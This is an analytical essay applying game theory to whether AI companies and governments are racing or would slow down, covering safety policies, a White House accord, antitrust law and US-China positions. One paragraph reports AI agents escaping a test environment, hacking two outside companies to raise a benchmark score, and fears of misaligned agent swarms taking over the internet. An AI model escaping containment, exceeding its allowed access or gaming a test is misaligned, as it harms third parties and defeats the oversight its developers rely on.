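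The companies generally raced. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in their own research. They usually co-operated only when a government made them, through nationalisation or a partnership, and deception was common even after teams agreed to slow down. Teams regularly stole each other's models and methods. They often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so no single team won. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this kind of sabotage into a deterrent.

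Such games can reveal moves that a matrix leaves out, and they show that informed people find these moves natural when playing a president or chief executive. They give little idea of how likely real leaders are to make the same moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators helped to design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They also acknowledge that the game was partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Many players came from circles already worried about AI. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the rest.

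## What companies and governments have done

Companies and governments have far more to lose than volunteers playing for small stakes in a laboratory. Their long record of choices up to December 2026 may reveal their pay-offs.

Much of that record consists of statements that everyone should slow down. If sincere, these statements rule out deadlock, but they fit several other games. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, but the same facts fit a stag hunt, which differs only in that a player who is sure its rivals are holding back will hold back too.

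| Behaviour | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Races if its rivals race | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Races if its rivals are sure to hold back | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Whether a company holds back when its rivals do is an imperfect test of its pay-offs, because a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may also hold back for fear of retaliation. The test is also hard to apply, since no frontier company has yet seen all its rivals stop. Until they do, a company can promise to hold back in that event without giving anything up, so actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence.

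### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

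In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

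The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has also adopted commitments aimed at meeting the industry standard when it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting it too. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

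Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plans once AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thinks every developer should then make a strong case that even users backed by the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing that developer's models. Its own plan for that stage is more modest and includes ambitious research on security, logs of all critical development work, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's speed-up in autumn 2026 is close to twofold.

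OpenAI's clause allows it to race if its rivals do, which fits every game in the table except chicken. Under its conditional commitments, Anthropic would also hold back if its rivals did, a combination that fits only a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic has never had to keep those commitments. Its withdrawal of the older promise is stronger evidence, and suggests that it does not see restraint as its best choice whatever its rivals do.

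### From Davos to the September essay

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei favoured a pause by every competitor. They were comparing a pause for everyone with a race, and neither said what he would do if his rivals had paused and he could carry on. Amodei's worry about enforcement, which Fudenberg and Koh quote, fits a prisoner's dilemma better than a stag hunt.

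In a June essay on AI that designs its own successors, Anthropic said it expected that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The condition includes verification but no penalties, which suggests a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to pause if the others do. But a company might also write this to look responsible, knowing that nobody could yet verify such a pause.

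On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Amodei later wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

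OpenAI's pause shows that it will stop after a serious accident of its own, but not how it would respond to a rival's restraint, because a company in any of these games might stop if continuing suddenly looked too dangerous. In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If so, the company did not take the danger seriously enough to stop until the damage was done.

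That July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the American government. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The letter's signatories asked for an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but not for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) found the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Signing it did not commit any company to anything. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

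Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside every frontier company, having companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, who do not in themselves slow anything down. Amodei wanted a coordinated slowdown that would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

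Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. They gave up nothing by agreeing, because nobody expected them to slow down before the others did. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's sale of shares looks more costly, but the company may not have given up much money. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu.

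Anthropic's later decision to put off training its next model by at least six weeks is stronger evidence, because Anthropic held back before any agreement existed. The decision suggests that Anthropic thought a short delay was worth the lost time even if nobody else followed. It does not show that Anthropic would accept a long pause if nobody else joined, since six weeks is a small part of a race that may last years.

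### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

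Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding". It includes no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, though it does not rule out later legislation. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Gan predicts that the accord will not slow development, because audits don't change either of the two things that make companies rush in his model. Companies would still compete for the commercial prize and still ignore part of the danger they create. A law requiring the audits would still let each company choose its own speed.

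A voluntary promise to go slowly would not help in this model either, because if all the companies adopted the common rule's pace, each would gain by speeding up again. The audits could still make development safer if they led companies to do more safety research, though the companies would offset part of that improvement by going faster.

The prediction follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that companies cannot respond to their rivals. If companies can respond, outside auditors might help by confirming that a rival had slowed. But the accord does not require anyone to publish the audits, so competitors may never see them.

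The accord is better evidence about the government than about the companies. Leaders at four of the six companies had backed slower development about two weeks earlier, so a president who wanted to limit its pace had an unusually good opportunity to propose doing so. Whatever pay-offs they faced, the companies had reason to sign, because the agreement left them free to race. Nvidia even profits when the others race, because it sells them chips.

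### Whether a joint slowdown protects incumbents

Critics suggest that the companies may be calling for restraint out of self-interest. Doctorow and Horowitz, cited by Fudenberg and Koh, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

Firms could want a government to slow them down even if AI were perfectly safe. In the simple spending contest described earlier, two firms that compete for a prize of 100 each spend 25 and expect to keep 25. If they agreed to spend only 5 each, their odds would stay the same and each would expect to keep 45. But a firm that broke the agreement could raise its expected pay-off to about 60 by spending 17. Two firms that cared only about money would therefore want a government to hold them both to a slower pace. They might well cite safety in public, because their own savings would be a weak argument for a law.

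The timing also somewhat supports this explanation, because some companies were about to sell shares. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch to investors. A joint slowdown might let these companies spend less without losing ground to each other.

How much a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on its design. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would keep out newcomers. Limiting only the pace of frontier development would let followers catch up, which a leader seeking protection should not want. In its scaling policy, Anthropic asks regulators to try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. This is weak evidence against the critics' explanation, since a company that wanted protection might make the same request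 to deflect suspicion.

Share prices give ambiguous evidence about whether AI companies would profit from a slowdown. Martin reports that AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay, so investors evidently did not expect a slowdown to make the listed companies richer. But Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed, and chip makers could lose sales from a slowdown that saved their customers money.

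A company can want a slowdown both to protect itself from competitors and to avoid a disaster. A slowdown that reduced the leaders' profits, perhaps by also requiring them to publish their methods or share any windfall, would reveal more about their motives. Companies that wanted only protection would refuse it, while those that feared a disaster enough would accept.

### What competition law allows

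American law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts normally treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without considering its purpose. Felstead explains that a joint pause might count as such an agreement because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

A company is allowed to pause alone, since this involves no agreement. Companies could also each sign a separate contract with an auditor that tests their models and tells them when to stop. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still limit another's output. A pause also needs commitments, inspections and penalties to work, and these would help a prosecutor prove an illegal agreement.

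Courts may not accept safety as a defence. Engineers once defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might be more lenient if the risk were catastrophic, but the companies could still face years of lawsuits and would have to pay triple damages if they lost.

This legal risk can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt with a shared loss of 25, each player gets 60 from mutual restraint and 51 from racing alone. If keeping to an agreement brought an expected legal cost of 10, mutual restraint would be worth only 50, and racing would be the best reply even to a rival that was certain to hold back. The absence of an agreement so far is therefore poor evidence that the companies would rather race.

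Congress could remove the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop when their models reached specified levels of capability, since developers who stop because the law requires it are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also help, though it would not bind state prosecutors.

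### What the American government has shown

The Trump administration has sometimes accepted delays to AI releases. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns, Fortune reported.

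So the government does not put speed above everything else. But these measures limit who can use a finished model and when, and do not stop a company from training the next one. Export controls are also a way to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

The day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump responded by blaming "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China, as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. If he literally meant that these things won't happen, he puts the shared danger close to zero, which makes racing his dominant strategy. If he also thinks that speed brings benefits, the game is deadlock.

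He also argued that winning would help to address the risks. This resembles Tan's saviour premium, so new evidence of danger might make someone who reasons this way race harder.

The US government has also turned down international coordination. In February, the American delegation to an AI summit in India promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety even though his summit with Xi had made progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) judged significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. By early December, the United States and China had not adopted a common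 rule on the speed of frontier development.

In a stag hunt, a government has reason to find out whether its rival would hold back, and talks are an easy way to start. Trump's refusal to hold them makes more sense if racing is the dominant strategy, or if he thinks China could not be trusted to keep any agreement. It does not prove that the United States would race against a cautious China, because China had not stopped developing AI when he refused.

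### Whether China wants to be first

China's published plans emphasise putting AI to use. In August 2025, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. This fits Ding's argument that a technology makes a country powerful by spreading through its economy. A government with this aim has less reason to be first to build the best model, because factories and hospitals can gain a great deal from one that is a few months behind.

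Other evidence suggests that China also wants AGI. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to its development. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has named AGI as his company's goal. Alibaba also named AGI as its goal in February 2025, when it announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years.

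American companies are spending far more than Chinese companies. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027. Alibaba's planned spending comes to about 0.1 per cent of Chinese GDP a year, though it is only one company. The United States has also acquired far more computing power for AI than China.

These differences do not show that China has chosen to hold back. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and a country that could not lead at the frontier would have good reason to emphasise adoption whether or not it wanted to lead. If Chinese companies had enough chips to take the lead and still used most of them to serve customers, that would be much better evidence of a preference for adoption than any plan written during a shortage.

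If China does care mainly about adopting AI, slower progress at the frontier would do it little harm, and it might accept a limit that a more ambitious rival would reject. It could also accept one because it is behind. The United States would need inspections in either case, because a government that only wanted to catch up would have reason to break the agreement once it had caught up.

### Which players act as if racing were dominant

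The American government comes closest. It has dismissed the danger in public, turned down talks and left speed out of an agreement with companies that had just asked for a slower pace. This behavior fits deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma best. It could also fit a stag hunt in which the American government trusts China very little, but then one would expect it to try harder to find out whether China would hold back.

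The companies' behavior fits more than one game. They race while their rivals race, call for a slowdown that binds everyone, and mostly avoid stopping alone. A company in a stag hunt would do all of this, and so would one in a prisoner's dilemma that wanted the government to impose a common rule. Companies that cared only about profit could behave the same way. Anthropic has given the most evidence of a stag hunt, through its conditional commitments and its six-week delay, but it has not yet shown what it would do if all its main rivals stopped.

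A pause by one company cannot show whether the others are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Each would still face several rivals that had not paused, so even a company that would gladly join a general pause might keep racing. A short pause by every leading American company, with evaluators inside each, would be a better test. In a stag hunt, companies that were confident their rivals had stopped would keep to the pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would look for ways to keep working, unless it feared that its rivals would find out and retaliate. Chinese developers would remain outside the pause, so a company that broke it to overtake its American rivals might blame Chinese competition.
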